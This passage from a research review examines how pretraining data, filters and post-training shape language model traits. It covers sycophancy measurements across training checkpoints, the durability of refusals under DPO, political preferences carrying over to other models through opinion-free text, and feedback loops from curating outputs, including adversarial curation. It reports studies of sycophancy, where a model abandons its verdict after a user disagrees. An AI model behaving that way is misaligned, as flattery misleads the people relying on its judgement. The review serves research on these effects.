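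A base model's values can reach an assistant through both the assistant's own pretraining and the reward model that grades it. Comparing Llama and Gemma doesn't show how much filters contribute, because the two differ in architecture, size and earlier training as well as in their data. In the experiment that removed text about AI from otherwise matched corpora, post-training shrank the difference in harmful choices between the resulting models by more than half.

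### Averages and individual questions

A model's average behaviour and its behaviour on particular questions can come from different stages of training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They presented a short moral story, supplied the model's first verdict themselves, and had the user disagree without giving a reason. They measured sycophancy as how much more likely the model was to change its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark from the user.

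In most model lines, the behaviour appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced instruction data. In Apertus 8B, it varied between 8 and 26 points during pretraining with no lasting trend, and supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 points in the base model to 27. The median size of the change from base model to finished assistant was 11 points, with some increases and some decreases.

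This seems to contradict the earlier finding that most base models rarely change an answer because of a misleading cue. The method may explain the difference, since abandoning a verdict that a researcher supplied is different from abandoning one the model reached itself. The result for Olmo also shows that a trait can appear before post-training without coming from web text.

Post-training mostly determined which questions a model gave way on. After accounting for verdicts that models changed even without pressure, Huang and Cai tried to predict the finished model's pattern of giving way across 240 stories. In their main comparison of models that shared a base, the base model's pattern removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while the pattern from the same model's DPO stage removed 85 to 98%. If emotional tone works similarly, an assistant could get its general warmth from pretraining,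 while post-training determines which subjects bring it out.

### Unusual prompts and later training

Two assistants can behave alike and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or text that criticises unsafe answers, then gave all six identical post-training.

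After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at similar rates. DPO on general preference data then reduced these refusals by 32 percentage points in the FineWeb-Edu copy but only 24 in the safety-text copy. The safety text had to come last to have this effect. When DCLM text followed it, refusals fell by an average of 36 points, compared with 21 when the order was reversed. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so the text had made refusal in general more durable.

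DCLM text gave no protection relative to FineWeb-Edu, and tests of personality, values and sycophancy found no consistent differences among the copies. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the two main quality filters affect an assistant differently, but the sources supplied only about 1% of each copy's pretraining, whereas a quality filter can affect all of it. Even the safety text had less effect when it made up a smaller share of the training text. Its advantage fell from 9 points to 3 when the same 500 million tokens followed 504 billion others, and to about half a point after 4 trillion.

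The method of later training also affects how much of an earlier preference survives. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in 11 different proportions. These models sided with Democrats between 0 and 99% of the time. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture rebalanced all of them. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, didn't restore balance with any mixture.

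Preferences that models had held for longer were also harder to override with a prompt. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, a prompt designed to override the preference flipped 10% of answers in those that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% in those that had leaned Republican from the start.

All of these preferences came from post-training, so extending the result to pretraining is a guess. If it does extend, a tone reinforced by both filtering and post-training would be very stable, while unusual prompts would more easily change one learned only in post-training. Adding 4chan text to pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later, so what a filter leaves out can affect later training too.

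Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on their models' answers to tasks that contained no opinion questions. The political preferences still carried over, so a preference can spread to other models through text that doesn't seem to express it.

### When people choose what later models learn from

People often ask a model for several versions of something and post the one they like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if the next model trains on those choices and the same steps repeat each round.

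1. The current model, with distribution p_t, produces K independent samples.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking sample x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K samples, where r(x), the reward, measures how much people like x.
3. The next model trains on the picks.

The outcome is the reweighting rule for filters, applied again in every round:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H_t(x)

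H_t(x) is K times the average chance that x is chosen over K − 1 other samples. It can't exceed K, so choosing between two samples can at most double an output's share in one round.

Suppose a model writes cheerful and sombre answers equally often, and people choose between two samples. If they always take a cheerful answer when they see one, a sombre answer gets through only when both samples are sombre. A cheerful share of p therefore becomes

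1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

The table also shows a milder case, in which the cheerful answer wins 60% of mixed pairs.

| Round | Cheerful share if cheerful always wins | Cheerful share if it wins 60% of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 65% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% |

When models are repeatedly retrained on samples picked by preference, a weak preference produces the same result as a strong one, but more slowly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each model trains only on picked samples and can represent any distribution, the average of e^r, where r is an output's preference score, rises to the highest value available at the start, and the variance of e^r falls to zero. If the first model gives the best-liked outputs positive probability, later models converge to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs.

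Outputs that people like equally keep their original proportions relative to each other. For example, if people judge answers only on correctness, and correct answers are sombre as often as wrong ones, the mix of cheerful and sombre answers doesn't change.

Each round raises the average of e^r by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. As in the Price equation, selection has more effect when there is more variation to select from. With very large K, t rounds of picking have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty for straying from the original model that shrinks as 1/t, so the public would in effect be doing unplanned preference training.

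Selection can also change traits it doesn't target. In one test with an image generator, the selection favoured pictures that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever their subject. The ten subjects were about equally common at first, but their shares grew steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others.

### How real data limits the drift

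Mixing in real data changes the outcome. If curated output makes up a share s of each round's training data and the rest is real text, half of it cheerful, the cheerful share settles where

p = (1 − s) · 0.5 + s(2p − p²)

| Curated output in the training data | Cheerful share in the long run, if cheerful always wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 33% | 62% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

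Real data stops the collapse but doesn't restore the original balance. Ferbach and colleagues prove both parts in general: the average of e^r stays above its starting level, and the distance from the real data stays bounded if there is enough of it. Writing λ for the ratio of curated to real data, their bound applies when λ is below 1/(K − 1):

D_KL(p_t ‖ p_real) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

Curated output has to stay below half of the data when the choice is between two samples, and below a quarter when it is among four. The bound is loose. With one third curated output and two samples, it allows a divergence of 0.69, while the cheerful share of 62% in the table corresponds to only 0.03.

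### Hostile choices and changing tastes

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a platform whose rival recruits users to pick bad outputs. If a fraction φ of users choose by a hostile reward, the effect on genuine users' satisfaction depends on (1 − φ) times the variance of e^r, where r is the genuine users' reward, and φ times the covariance of e^r with its hostile version. Satisfaction still rises if the covariance is positive or zero, but it is no longer guaranteed to rise if the covariance is negative.

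The same calculation applies to ordinary users with opposite tastes. If 40% of users always pick the sombre answer and the rest always pick the cheerful one, cheerful answers win 60% of mixed pairs, which produces the column with slower drift in the first table. If 60% pick the sombre answer, the drift reverses. In that case, adding real data limits the drift but doesn't undo it. With half real data, the cheerful share settles at 45%, still below where it began. Wei and Zhang likewise conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence.

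Tastes can also follow what people see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe preferences as a list of numbers, w, that moves a little towards the model's average output after every round:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β)w_t + β · (average features of the new model's output)

β sets how quickly people adapt. When models train only on curated output, this system has many possible end points, each consisting of a single kind of output. An output with a large enough early lead wins, even if people had no lasting preference for it. In the researchers' test with an image generator, users who initially preferred aeroplanes ended up with over 95% aeroplanes after 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to cats. When 90% of each round's data was real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

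With enough real data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. At a moderate sharpness of choice (τ = 1 in the paper's notation), the proof only covers cases where curated output is less than 0.3% of the data, but the experiment was stable at 10% with much sharper choices.

Choosing the right real data can also protect rare kinds of output. Wei and colleagues wanted four kinds of image to each keep at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real images failed to achieve this when it made up half the training data, but a mix weighted towards those four kinds succeeded when it made up only a third. The same method could presumably protect rare registers of writing.

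### Where the web differs from the theory

None of these studies measured such a loop in a web corpus, and several of their assumptions don't hold on the web. The theory assumes that every sample was chosen from alternatives, but people post a lot of output without comparing it to anything else. Most of the Reddit votes in one study also came from people who hadn't opened the post. Both make selection weaker than the formula assumes. Corpora also keep old pages, including those written before chatbots were common, so new models don't train only on their predecessors' output.

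The models also assume a fixed supply of real text. But Wei and colleagues note that some recent research suggests people pick up phrases and opinions from AI systems. If so, human writing will drift too and do less to limit drift in language models. The web also contains output from many language models and many groups of users, whose preferences could partly cancel out or, if most assistants sound alike, reinforce each other.

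The theory leaves out the quality filters applied between rounds. DCLM's filter favours text that resembles chatbot answers, so it may well pass AI-written pages more often than others. If curated AI output made up 10% of a pool and a filter passed it three times as often as other text, it would make up 25% of the corpus. In the two-sample example, that would raise the long-run cheerful share from 53% to 58%. The posted answers come from assistants that have already been post-trained, so they also bring any tone added by post-training back into the pretraining data.
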